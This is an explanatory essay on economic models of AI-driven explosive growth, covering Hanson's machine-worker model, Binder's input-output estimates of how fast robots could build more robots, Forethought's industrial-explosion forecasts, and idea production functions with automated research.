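Machines may never take over all work. Some customers, for instance, might pay for the status of being served by a real person. If jobs like these keep an exponent of 0.05, one fifth of labor's original 0.25, Hanson finds that output grows 31 percent a year, doubling every 27 months instead of every 18. Wages change far more than growth does, because human workers now receive a constant share of a rapidly growing economy. Their wages rise by about 30 percent a year instead of halving every two years.

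In the basic model, machines become able to compete for every human job at once. Hanson's second version ranks a continuous range of jobs by how large an advantage people have over computers. Computers do the jobs up to some point in this ranking, and people do the rest. As computers get cheaper, that point moves up and computers' share of the combined exponent of 0.27 grows. Hanson's original values correspond to computers doing about 7 percent of jobs.

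If computers could never do more than a certain share of jobs, growth would settle at a rate in between. By the same formula, it would be 8 percent a year with a quarter of jobs automated, 16 percent with half and 27 percent with three quarters. Growth of 30 percent would require automating about 80 percent of jobs. These figures assume an elasticity of substitution of one between jobs. If jobs complement each other more strongly, the remaining human jobs limit growth much more.

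The change could also be quick. Suppose people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. Hanson calculates that if computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year, computers could go from doing a quarter of jobs to doing three quarters in four years. Over those years, output per person would more than double and the wage would fall by a quarter.

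How long wages keep rising depends on the jobs where people have the greatest advantage over computers. If that advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices. Wages can keep growing if the advantage increases quickly enough toward that end of the range of jobs.

### When experience drives progress

In the model so far, technology improves at the same speed however fast the economy grows. Hanson also tried learning by doing, where progress comes from experience in production. General technology improves with the total amount the economy has ever produced, raised to a power φ. The price of computers falls with total past computer use, raised to a power ψ.

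In steady growth, cumulative output grows as fast as output, so

t = φ × g

The experience that lowers computer prices grows at the same rate as the number of computers, which is g + c. Therefore

c = ψ × (g + c), or c = ψ × g / (1 − ψ)

Hanson's paper prints an intermediate line with c = ψ × g. This must be a slip, because his numbers would then require a ψ of about 8, while he assumes that it is below one and reports 0.89. His final formula agrees with the derivation here. With h for the exponent of human labor and m for that of all computers, including machine workers, it is

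g = h × n / (1 − 0.50 − φ − m / (1 − ψ))

To match the original economy, with 4.3 percent growth and computer prices that halve every two years, φ has to be 0.232 and ψ 0.889. Hanson then let machines take over a tiny part of labor's exponent:

| Exponent of human labor | Bottom of the fraction | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.250 | 0.087 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| 0.245 | 0.042 | 8.8% | 8 years |
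| 0.241 | 0.006 | 64% | 13 months |
| 0.240 | below zero | no steady rate | none |

Lowering the exponent to 0.241 would only shorten the doubling time from 16 years to 14 if there were no learning by doing. With learning by doing, steady growth ends before machines have taken over 4 percent of labor's exponent, and the growth rate then keeps rising.

The result is so extreme because the economy starts close to the point where steady growth turns into accelerating growth. A ψ of 0.889 means the price of computers falls by 46 percent each time cumulative experience with them doubles. With this value, experience accounts for the whole decline in prices. If half of the decline would have happened anyway, for example because of progress in physics, steady growth would last until machines had taken over about half of labor's exponent. Replacing all workers would still lead to accelerating growth.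 Hanson left learning by doing out of his main results to keep them conservative.

### The projection from past growth

Hanson expected readers to dismiss an economy that doubles every 18 months, so he cited a separate projection based on historical growth. Its median date for a shift to doubling every one to two years was about 2025, though he stressed that the uncertainty was large. By coincidence, long-term price trends also suggested that cheap computers would match the human brain's processing power in 2025.

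The projection treats history as a series of growth modes, periods in which the economy doubles at fairly regular intervals. The May 2000 revision of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) uses estimates of world output and population over two million years. In Hanson's preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and the industrial mode has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years. Hunting and farming each lasted eight or nine doublings. He then assumed that the next mode would resemble the earlier ones in how long it takes to arrive and how much faster it is.

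The forecast varied a great deal between versions. Hanson's June 1998 post *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) suggested that a new growth mode would begin within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. The preferred version in the May 2000 revision gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. A simpler version with four modes gives anything from 18 days to four years, with possible starting dates of 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. A further revision in December 2000 (2000) suggested a doubling time measured in days, at some point in the next century. Because there are only three or four past changes to fit, a small difference in how the curves match history changes the forecast a lot.

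No such change had happened by the end of 2025. A doubling time of one to two years would mean continuously compounded growth of 35 to 69 percent a year. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, which uses estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong, world output doubled in the 15 years to 1975 and again in the 20 years to 1995, and the next doubling has taken even longer. Coefficient Giving, in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes growth since about 1900 as roughly constant.

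Missing a median date isn't much evidence against a forecast, because half of the probability lies after that date. The slowdown is a bigger problem for the version that Hanson preferred. In that version, the industrial mode overtakes the farming mode in 2020, which implies growth of about 5.5 percent that year and more afterward, but the actual doubling time of over 20 years means growth of less than 3.5 percent. Hanson tested his method by fitting it only to data up to 1900. The simpler version then predicted a 35-fold increase in world output by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while the preferred one predicted only 22-fold. He concluded that the method was less reliable about dates than about growth rates, but it has since overestimated the growth rate too.

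The projection and the 2001 model don't depend on each other. The missed date is weak evidence about whether machine workers would raise growth, because machines had not replaced most human labor by 2025. But the projection no longer gives much support to the claim that 45 percent growth is a normal next step in history.

### From 18 months to one month

Hanson later predicted even faster growth. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an essay for IEEE Spectrum, he expected the world economy to double every week to every month after the next transition. He reasoned that the two previous transitions had made growth 60 to 250 times as fast. Dividing the essay's current doubling time of 15 years by these factors gives three weeks to three months, so his prediction fits the 6.3-year doubling time from his earlier work better. The website for his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, about an economy run by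 computer copies of human brains, gives a doubling time of a few weeks. A more recent post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, puts the transition some time in the next few centuries and the doubling time at a few months or less.

The 2001 model can produce monthly doubling, but not with conservative values. The combined exponents would have to be about 0.986, by the calculation in the multiplier table. If they stayed at 0.77, computer prices would have to halve every five weeks instead of every two years.

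The essay gives three reasons why growth would speed up, and each has a counterpart in the model. First, people can build machine workers faster than they can raise and educate children, which Hanson thought could easily double or quadruple growth. In the model, this alone raises growth by only about half, from 2.9 to 4.3 percent. Second, machine workers become cheaper as fast as computers do, which takes growth to 45 percent. Third, a faster-growing economy uses more computers and puts more resources into improving them. This effect, called learning by doing, is the only one of the three that could raise growth much beyond 45 percent without higher exponents.

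In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, the economist Bryan Caplan puts the chance of the economy doubling every month at one in a million at most, even if brain copies do arrive. He argues that something as simple as zoning could prevent it, and that natural resources and suitable locations would also run short. He accuses Hanson of mechanically applying standard growth theory to a situation it wasn't designed for. Hanson replied that people could have made the same argument before farming and before industry, and that societies eventually overcame the obstacles. Caplan answered that to keep doubling every month, an economy would have to overcome more and more bottlenecks, faster and faster.

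Hanson's reply is a good answer to the claim that growth can never speed up again, but it doesn't show that growth could reach any particular rate. In June 1998, Hanson himself listed the same bottlenecks that Caplan raises. Machine workers would remove the shortage of labor but not the need for land or building permits. The 2001 model represents all such limits by the gap between the combined exponents and one, and Hanson assumed the size of that gap rather than measuring it.

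## Estimating how fast machines could build more machines

The robot models above assume a replication rate, and Hanson's model assumes a set of exponents. Economists can instead estimate how fast real machines could build more machines, using government statistics on what each industry buys from every other industry and how much equipment it owns. They can then calculate how fast all the industries could expand if they used their whole output to build more of themselves.

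### Von Neumann's growth model

The method comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, whose growth model appeared in English in 1945. In his model, industries make goods from other goods, and all output goes back into production. He looked for the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together without any running short of an input.

Suppose an economy has two industries, one making machines and the other making buildings. For each unit of yearly output, an industry needs 1 unit of its own good and 0.5 units of the other. If each produces 100 units a year, the machine industry needs 100 machines and 50 buildings, and the building industry needs 50 machines and 100 buildings. The economy therefore has 150 of each. A year's output adds 100 to each stock of 150, so the economy grows by 67 percent. If 10 percent of the stock wears out each year, 15 of the new units replace old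 ones, and growth is 57 percent. This calculation uses the earlier formula s × A − d with everything saved. If the industries also used up 25 of every 100 units as materials, growth would fall to 40 percent.

With many industries, the same condition has to hold for every good:

yearly output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out capital + g × capital in use

Here g is the growth rate. Only one mix of industries lets them all grow at the highest g, and an economy with a different mix starts out slower. Suppose only a fifth of the machines and buildings are in the two industries above, and the rest make consumer goods. Each year the economy makes only 20 new machines and 20 new buildings, and its capital grows by 3 percent after subtracting wear. If people kept the consumer industries at their current size and put all other output into making machines and buildings, the total stock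 would take about five years to double. The second doubling would take less than two years, and later ones would approach 1.2 years.

### Growth with free labor

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, applied this method to the United States in his series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He combined official tables for 398 industries in 2017 with data on each industry's equipment, buildings and depreciation, and on public infrastructure such as roads and water systems. He assumed that every industry keeps its 2017 production methods, except that robots and AI do the work of people.

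Binder first assumes that this replacement labor is free. If factories run as many hours as they do now, the economy can grow at a continuously compounded rate of 61 percent a year and double in 1.1 years. But most factories are idle for part of the week. If they ran around the clock with normal pauses for maintenance and cooling, as in a wartime mobilization, growth would be 85 percent a year. Binder calls this round-the-clock operation emergency utilization. He expects an automated economy to do somewhat better, because robots can service machines faster than people can.

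These rates are much higher than the worked example allows. With three dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, the economy in that example could grow by at most 33 percent a year, even if it saved all its output and nothing wore out. Binder's economy grows faster because much of today's capital is in housing, shops and hospitals, and an economy devoted to building machines needs few of these.

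The result doesn't depend much on using American data. Binder repeated the calculation for 18 industrial countries and found similar rates in all but Ireland and the United Kingdom, which he set aside because of problems with their data.

### What it costs to replace workers

Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000, reasoning that it needs roughly the same parts as a car. Humanoid robots currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but companies make few of them and do a lot of custom engineering. In a later article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), he notes that Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500 and that Tesla reportedly aims for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus.

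A robot that does work worth $30 an hour almost nonstop produces about $260,000 of work a year, so a $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks. Because it works about four times as many hours as a person, it costs $7,500 per worker replaced.

Replacing a worker also requires computing power. Binder relies on a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that 10^15 calculations per second are probably enough to match a human brain, with a plausible range spanning four orders of magnitude. A server with eight AI chips can do 30 times as many. It costs $425,000, including its share of the data center, and can replace about 130 workers rather than 30 because people work only about 2,000 hours a year. Binder puts its payback time at about a week, but his figures imply about two and a half weeks, since 130 workers at $70,000 each cost $9.1 million a year.

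Including these costs lowers growth only from 0.85 to 0.79 a year. Robots and data centers together make up about 2 percent of output in the fastest-growing economy, and the factories, mines and power plants that robots work in require far more capital. The main difference from the Cobb-Douglas economy with robots is that Binder's robots need as much equipment as the people they replace, while a $10,000 robot in the Cobb-Douglas economy used only $5,000 of equipment.

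If robots and computing cost ten times as much, growth falls to 0.46 a year and the doubling time rises from about 10 months to 18. In a later article, Binder says that a tenfold cost increase would not change growth significantly, but a drop of two fifths is hard to call insignificant.

### Mining, construction delays and consumption

Binder then adds three more adjustments. The table shows growth per year after each one, with the previous ones still in place:

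| | Current hours | Full capacity in current shifts | Emergency utilization | Every hour of the week | Doubling time, emergency utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 11 months |
| Twice the capital for mining and drilling | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 12 months |
| Construction delays | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 14 months |
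| Some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 2.2 years |

The mining adjustment is needed because companies use up the best deposits first, so each further ton takes more equipment. For metals, the effect on growth is small. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines will need two to three times as much capital over the first several doublings of the economy, and that this, together with smaller increases for other ores, will reduce growth by about 0.02 a year.

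Fossil fuels matter much more. Building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. If mining and drilling took five times as much capital instead of twice as much, the growth rate before accounting for construction delays would be 0.50 a year instead of 0.70.

Binder intends the doubling in mining and drilling costs to also cover the switch from fossil fuels to renewable power, which looks too optimistic. When he models the switch directly, growth before accounting for construction delays is 0.45 a year with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, and 0.50 with nuclear power, both at projected 2030 costs. The 0.59 in the table therefore fits an economy that still runs mostly on fossil fuels.

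Construction delays slow growth because a half-finished factory produces nothing. In the two-industry economy above, before subtracting wear, a half-year wait between making a good and using it lowers growth from 67 to 52 percent a year, and a two-year wait lowers it to 34 percent. The same delay lowers growth more in an economy that would otherwise grow faster.

Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Materials arrive throughout construction, so on average they wait about half the construction time, and a six-month wait implies a one-year project. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. His assumption for structures seems reasonable for an economy where construction crews never stop working.

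The last adjustment allows for consumption. Binder uses a standard formula for how much people would choose to save:

growth = (maximum growth − discount rate) / η

The discount rate is how much less people value consumption for each year they have to wait, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. His results fit a discount rate of about 10 percent and an η of about 1.5. With these values, people reinvest a little over half of output after replacing worn-out capital, far more than they do today.

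At 0.32 a year, the economy grows by 38 percent annually, which barely counts as explosive growth. By a rough calculation, the solar-powered economy with the same delays and saving would grow at about 0.2 a year, doubling every three and a half years. So with today's production methods, whether growth is explosive depends on how much people save and which energy they use, even when machines can do all the work.

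### Changing the mix of industries

All of these rates assume that the economy already has the best mix of industries for growth. The actual US economy is very different:

| Industry | Share of output today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
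| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

These six industries' share of output would rise from 10 percent today to 62 percent. Both shares are measured at today's prices, which would change a great deal during the shift. The present mix makes sense while people do the work, because there would be no one to run more factories.

In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the fastest way to change the mix of industries without lowering anyone's consumption. He combines the industries into 71 groups to keep the problem manageable. Machinery and metals can double within months because they start small. Power generation and other utilities grow most slowly, since they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital to expand. Everything needs energy, so Binder uses utility output to measure the size of the economy.

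At emergency utilization, utilities take 2.4 years to double if there are no construction delays and almost all additional output goes into investment. The second doubling takes 1.4 years and the third 1.1. With current factory hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years. Less saving and longer delays slow down the transition at emergency utilization as follows:

| Share of output saved | Construction delay | First doubling | Second doubling |
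|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | 6 months | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 1 year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 30% | None | 3.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 30% | 6 months | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 30% | 1 year | 6.7 years | over 3 years |

Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. Saving more than about 70 percent of output doesn't shorten this, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Tearing down shops and offices to reuse their parts saves a few months at most, because most existing capital either produces things people still need or, like housing, is of little use for building factories.

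The model has about 20 million robots after four years. Binder compares this with a 2025 study of robot supply chains by the research institute Epoch AI, which found that companies could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged.

Real investors would probably take longer than the single planner in Binder's model, who makes every investment decision and knows in advance how the transition will go. But the model starts on the day that robots and AI can run the whole economy. By then, companies may already have moved a lot of investment into automation, which would shorten the transition.

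### Fixed production methods

In Parts 1 and 2, industries can't replace one input with another (the elasticity of substitution is zero). A steel mill with cheap robots therefore uses as much equipment per ton as one with expensive workers. This tends to make the estimates too low, because real companies would adapt to the new prices.

Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets companies adapt, using only methods that exist or have existed. The simplest change is to remove what companies buy only because they employ people, such as offices and payroll services. This alone brings growth to 0.88 a year after accounting for construction delays. Binder also lets companies run their plants more like the best ones in their industry, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and use more robot labor with less equipment. Together, all these changes bring growth to between 1.28 and 1.41 a year.

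He also found that with free labor, the American economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as that of 2017. Between those years, manufacturers added equipment to save on workers, which raised output per worker but also the amount of capital needed for each unit of output. If robots are cheap, the old methods become attractive again. When producers of 97 comparable goods can choose the cheapest method from five different years, and most of the other changes are included, the estimate is 1.69 to 1.84 a year.

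Binder's central estimate after Part 3 is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months, which is much less certain than the figures in Part 1. He estimates that robots and computing would cost about 8 percent of today's wages, but economists have only measured how companies respond to much smaller wage changes. He is most confident about removing offices and similar costs, so the 0.88 figure has the strongest support. He did not recalculate the effects of depletion for the new methods.

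Assuming that production methods stay fixed can also overstate growth. In the model, the thousandth new steel mill performs as well as the average existing one. Apart from the mining adjustment, the model assumes that production gets no harder as the economy grows, although good sites and water supplies could run short.

### Dollar values and physical goods

The tables record purchases in dollars, but the calculation is about physical goods. If every industry made a single uniform product and charged all buyers the same price, measuring output in physical units, such as tons of steel, instead of dollars wouldn't change the growth rate. But real industries make many products, and the calculation assumes that a dollar's worth of one is as useful as a dollar's worth of any other from the same industry. For example, the 2017 tables combine iron mining with precious metals, so a dollar's worth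 of iron ore counts the same as a dollar's worth of gold.

The level of detail has a modest effect on the result. The free-labor rate for the United States is 0.61 a year with 398 industries, 0.57 with 71, and 0.54 with 45 and somewhat different data. But averages can hide a bottleneck in a particular product. Readers asked whether advanced computer chips, which take years to bring into production, might be one. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips need only a small part of total capital and that building more chip factories can make up for long lead times, but said he hadn't looked into chips in detail and that a larger industry group might hide the problem.

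The best evidence that the tables are reliable is a projection by the economist Wassily Leontief, who developed this kind of analysis in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief's 1945 projection of US steel needs in 1950 was correct to within a couple of percentage points. But the industrial mix changed much less in those five years than it would here, where machinery's share of output rises sixteenfold.

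Binder's growth rates also describe physical output rather than GDP, which weights goods by their prices. Manufactured goods would become very cheap, while services that people insist on getting from other people would become relatively expensive. GDP could then grow much more slowly than the number of machines. Binder prefers the physical measure because military power and material living standards depend on how much an economy can build. His growth rate of 0.59 a year is therefore not directly comparable with the 45 percent in Hanson's model.

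### Forethought's robot doubling times

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought reached a similar figure in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect AI to transform physical production in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they argue could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers and factories become fully automated. Eventually, nanotechnology takes over production.

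The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, but people built those robots. Hadshar and Davidson used several approaches to estimate the doubling time for robots that build more robots, and tentatively put it at around a year with current physical technology, rather than a month or a decade. By Binder's figures, a robot can earn back its price in six weeks, but doubling the number of robots that have work to do would take longer because the factories and power plants they use would have to double too.

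If robot technology stayed the same, the number of robots would grow at a constant rate, as capital does in the AK model. Hadshar and Davidson expect the technology to improve, so that each doubling in the number of robots takes less time than the last. They base this on learning curves, which describe the same learning by doing as in Hanson's model. If each doubling cut the resources needed for a robot and everything it works with by 20 percent, a first doubling of 12 months would be followed by doublings of about 10 and 8 months. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of robot technology doubles perhaps every one to four years. The efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less.

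Robots are only a small part of what has to double. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing is 1.4 percent of output, so cheaper robots alone would barely speed up growth. Learning would also have to reduce the capital needed for construction, machinery and electricity. The US record since 1947 is discouraging, because industry gained decades of experience while the rate at which it could have grown with free labor fell by more than half. But manufacturers were trying to save labor in those decades, and an automated economy would have much more reason to save capital.

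Readers of *The Industrial Explosion* objected mostly about resources. Hadshar and Davidson had argued that shortages never capped GDP growth in the past, because people found substitutes, used resources more efficiently or got better at mining. One reader replied that for most of history, people lived close to the limit of what their land could feed, and that growth would probably have been much faster with unlimited good land. This is a strong objection to the historical claim, but it doesn't show which resource would stop a robot economy or when.

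Another objection was that a solar panel takes about a year to produce the energy used to make it, so an economy that runs on solar power can't grow much faster than that. A second reader replied that this limit applies to current panels but not to all possible technology. Some plants, such as duckweed, run on sunlight and double within days.

Binder's calculations in Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* support both sides. With current methods, switching to solar power lowers maximum growth from 1.15 to 0.48 a year, before construction delays. Power generation becomes the bottleneck because that industry needs 1.6 years to produce enough to replace its own capital. But a lightweight solar system built to last only one year could generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. After including factories and delays, Binder finds that such a system could double in ten days to a month.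 It would need technology that nobody has yet deployed at scale, and he notes that complex products such as robots and chips might limit the economy's growth instead.

### Whether robots could do the work

Binder and Forethought both assume full automation in their estimates, so their agreement is not evidence that it will happen. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot. He points out that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s, from handling radioactive material to surgery. He thinks the hardware is good enough and only competent control is missing.

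These examples show that machines can do some difficult physical jobs, but not that a $30,000 robot could do nearly all industrial jobs at human speed, almost without stopping. If robots worked at a third of human speed, they would cost three times as much per worker replaced, but growth would still be well above 0.46 a year before accounting for mining costs and delays. If even one essential step in making machines still needed people, however, the method could no longer give the long-run growth rate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because everyone could move to that task.

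Vasco Grilo raised a broader objection when he reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder. He wrote that Binder's analyses show that such growth is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. Grilo is right, and Binder partly agrees. Binder describes the prediction of slow growth as a technological claim that full automation won't happen, and accepts that it may be correct.

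### Whether anyone would want the output

The calculation doesn't account for whether anyone would buy what the machines produce. An economy growing at the maximum rate makes almost nothing for consumers, and its steel and machinery are useful only for making more steel and machinery. Investors would fund this growth only if they expected someone to want the output eventually.

Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, even before people start wanting things that are too expensive today. That is a good reason to expect demand for the first few doublings. But output grows tenfold in little more than three doublings, which would take about seven years at a growth rate of 0.32 a year once the mix of industries has changed.

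For growth beyond that, he relies mainly on competition. If two countries of equal size could both grow at 0.80 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have twice the production after two years. Few governments would want to fall behind like this, and Binder argues that companies face similar pressure. Even if some governments banned the robots, others could allow them and soon be much richer. So it is plausible that someone would keep reinvesting, but how much they would save depends on politics as well as economics and can't be estimated from input-output tables.

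## When improving technology makes growth keep accelerating

In the AK model, growth settles at s × A − d if the replication rate, A, stays fixed. If A rises by a constant percentage each year, s × A rises by the same percentage, so the growth rate rises almost exponentially.

In the earlier table, robots that cost $30,000 gave an A of 0.82 and growth of 15.5 percent a year. Now let better technology raise A by 10 percent a year. Existing machines also become more productive, so output grows faster than capital:

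growth of output = s × A − d + growth of A

With the same saving rate of 25 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, the next ten years look like this (growth rates are continuously compounded):

| Year | A | Growth of output | Output | Output if A stays at 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 25.5% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 30.0% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 35.6% | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 1.49 | 42.4% | 7.3 | 2.5 |
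| 8 | 1.82 | 50.6% | 18 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 60.7% | 56 | 4.7 |

Slower progress has the same effect over a longer period. If A rises by only 2 percent a year, growth goes from 17.5 percent to 22 percent in ten years and to 53 percent in fifty.

Trammell and Korinek call this double-exponential growth. It is a Type I explosion, so output never becomes infinite. They argue that A would rise because, once workers no longer limit output, companies gain more from improving machines than from making workers more productive.

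### How research produces technology

In these formulas, technology improves at whatever rate the economist chooses. To explain that rate, economists use an idea production function, which gives technological progress from research effort and the technology that already exists:

growth of A = constant × N^λ / A^β

N is the number of researchers, and A now stands for technology in general, which multiplies the output of the whole economy. The exponent λ measures the returns to adding researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only 41 percent faster, because researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast once technology has doubled.

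For growth to stay constant, N^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. In the long run, therefore:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of N

Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated λ/β for the American economy, and Trammell and Korinek put their result at about one third. At that value, each doubling of technology requires eight times as many researchers to keep progress at the same speed.

This theory explains why growth stayed roughly constant in the twentieth century even though the number of researchers kept rising. It also implies that growth will slow as population growth does. In his 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson gave about a 75 percent probability that population growth ultimately drove recent growth in income per person. He thought growth would most likely slow gradually unless AI became much better.

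### When machines do the research

If machines do the research, better technology raises output, some of that output is used to build more machines, and those machines improve technology further. This loop doesn't form when people do the research, because richer countries don't have more children, so better technology doesn't produce more researchers. Whether the loop makes growth accelerate depends on how much each improvement adds to research and how much harder it makes the next improvement.

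For the simplest case, let machines do all the research while production still needs a constant number of workers. With a as capital's exponent, output is proportional to A × K^a. In the long run, capital grows in line with output, so K is also proportional to A × K^a. Solving for K gives

K proportional to A^(1/(1 − a))

With a capital share of one third, doubling technology eventually raises capital 2.8-fold. If a constant fraction of capital does research, K can replace N in the idea production function:

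growth of A proportional to A^(λ/(1 − a) − β)

When the exponent is positive, every improvement speeds up the next, and growth is hyperbolic. The condition is therefore

λ/β > 1 − a

Trammell and Korinek derive this condition from a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019). Treating capital as proportional to output is a shortcut, because capital lags behind output when growth accelerates, but they cite a full proof of the condition.

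With a capital share of one third, growth explodes only if λ/β exceeds two thirds. λ/β is estimated at one third, so automated research alone is not enough. If machines and workers are gross complements in production, λ/β has to exceed 1, because capital can then grow only as fast as technology and the number of workers together.

Automating production as well raises capital's exponent, which makes it easier for growth to keep accelerating. Using Bloom and colleagues' estimate, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that growth is hyperbolic if the exponent exceeds 0.68. When machines can do all the work in production, the exponent is 1 and any positive λ makes growth hyperbolic.

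The next table shows what happens to the growth of technology each time technology doubles, with a λ of 1 and a β of 3:

| Capital's exponent | Growth rate of technology after technology doubles |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 65% lower |
| 1/2 | 50% lower |
| 2/3 | unchanged |
| 3/4 | twice as high |
| 4/5 | four times as high |

Growth is steady only if capital's exponent is exactly two thirds. Davidson argues that most models in which research explains steady growth depend on a coincidence like this. Peretto (2020) presents one that doesn't, in which new firms spread research thinner at exactly the rate that keeps growth steady. Davidson finds this implausible because the number of firms would have to grow faster than the population. Steady growth, which the Solow model assumes, is therefore hard to explain once technology has to come from research.

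The condition determines whether growth accelerates but not how fast. A λ of 0.5 and a β of 1.5 also give a ratio of one third. With those values and a capital exponent of four fifths, growth doubles each time technology doubles, instead of quadrupling. If technology starts out improving by 2 percent a year, the formula reaches infinity after about 50 years instead of 25. Bloom and colleagues' data are consistent with both cases, because they determine only the ratio.

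Automating only part of research can also be enough to keep growth accelerating. If research combines human and machine work in a Cobb-Douglas formula, automating a fraction of it multiplies λ by that fraction. With capital's exponent at four fifths and λ/β at one third, growth would be hyperbolic once machines did more than 60 percent of research. As with the jobs in Hanson's model, a lower elasticity of substitution between tasks would make the tasks left to people limit growth more.

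### Fast progress without an explosion

When the condition fails, automated research can still speed up growth. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines and workers are gross complements in production, automating research raises technology's long-run growth rate from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, technology improves by 0.5 percent a year instead of 0.33, which is a 50 percent increase but adds only about 0.17 percentage points.

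The transition could be much faster. By one estimate, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This computing capacity has doubled about every ten months. If all research effort grew that fast for long enough, technology would grow 28 percent a year, assuming a λ/β of one third.

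Computing capacity can't keep growing so much faster than the economy, because people still have to help make the chips. But information processing equipment accounts for less than 2 percent of American output, so companies could expand it many times over before reaching that limit. Automated research might also lead to automated production before then, which would turn a temporary burst of growth into lasting acceleration.

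### Why estimates for chips and software differ

The estimate of one third is an average for the whole economy, and the ratio varies widely between industries. Semiconductor efficiency has doubled roughly every 18 months, while the number of researchers in the industry has grown only a fifth as fast. That implies a λ/β of about 5. But the industry also uses discoveries from other fields, so its own researchers may be responsible for only part of the improvement.

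For software, Trammell and Korinek cite a review finding that the computing needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year, which means efficiency has roughly doubled. The number of AI researchers has grown somewhat more slowly than efficiency, which puts λ/β above 1.

Software also has a more direct feedback loop. If better software halves the computing a virtual researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. When λ/β exceeds 1, software progress accelerates even if the chips and the rest of the economy stay the same.

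Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives about a 50 percent chance that the software loop alone could sustain acceleration. It gives about 65 percent for improving chip technology alone and 80 percent for producing more chips. These are judgments rather than statistical estimates, and they assume that AI research has already been automated.

Even the economy-wide ratio may be different for machines. Trammell and Korinek cite research by Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who found that the average ability of researchers fell as more people went into research. They estimate that λ/β would be about three fifths without this decline. With AI, companies could avoid the decline by copying the best system.

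Three fifths falls just short of the two thirds required at a capital share of one third. But at the American labor share of 52.8 percent reported for mid-2026, the requirement would be only 0.53, which three fifths exceeds. So under Cobb-Douglas, whether automated research alone leads to an explosion can depend on which measure of the labor share an economist uses.

### What could hold automated research back

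Some research has to happen in sequence, so even a thousand laboratories can't finish a ten-year trial in a week. If progress has a maximum speed however many researchers there are, automation moves the economy toward that speed, and growth would be faster but steady. AI might also raise the maximum, for example by combining many researchers into one large system whose parts communicate much faster than people can. Nobody has measured how much this would help.

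Progress may also require information that only comes from using technology in practice, as in Hanson's learning by doing. Language models improved quickly partly because developers could use text that people had spent decades putting on the internet. If further progress depends on new data from the economy, research can't get far ahead of production.

The need for profit could also limit research. A company that invents a better process earns extra profits only until someone improves on it, so if inventions arrive too quickly, none of them pays for itself. In one model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, innovation takes two steps and AI speeds up only one. Inventions then become obsolete sooner, companies invest less in the other step, and growth falls. This constraint applies to research that companies do for profit, so governments could weaken it by paying for research.

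In Jones (2025), the effect of AI on a research field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. The effect can therefore differ greatly between designing software and developing cancer drugs, and a fast gain in one field is poor evidence of an equal gain in another.

### When population grew with output

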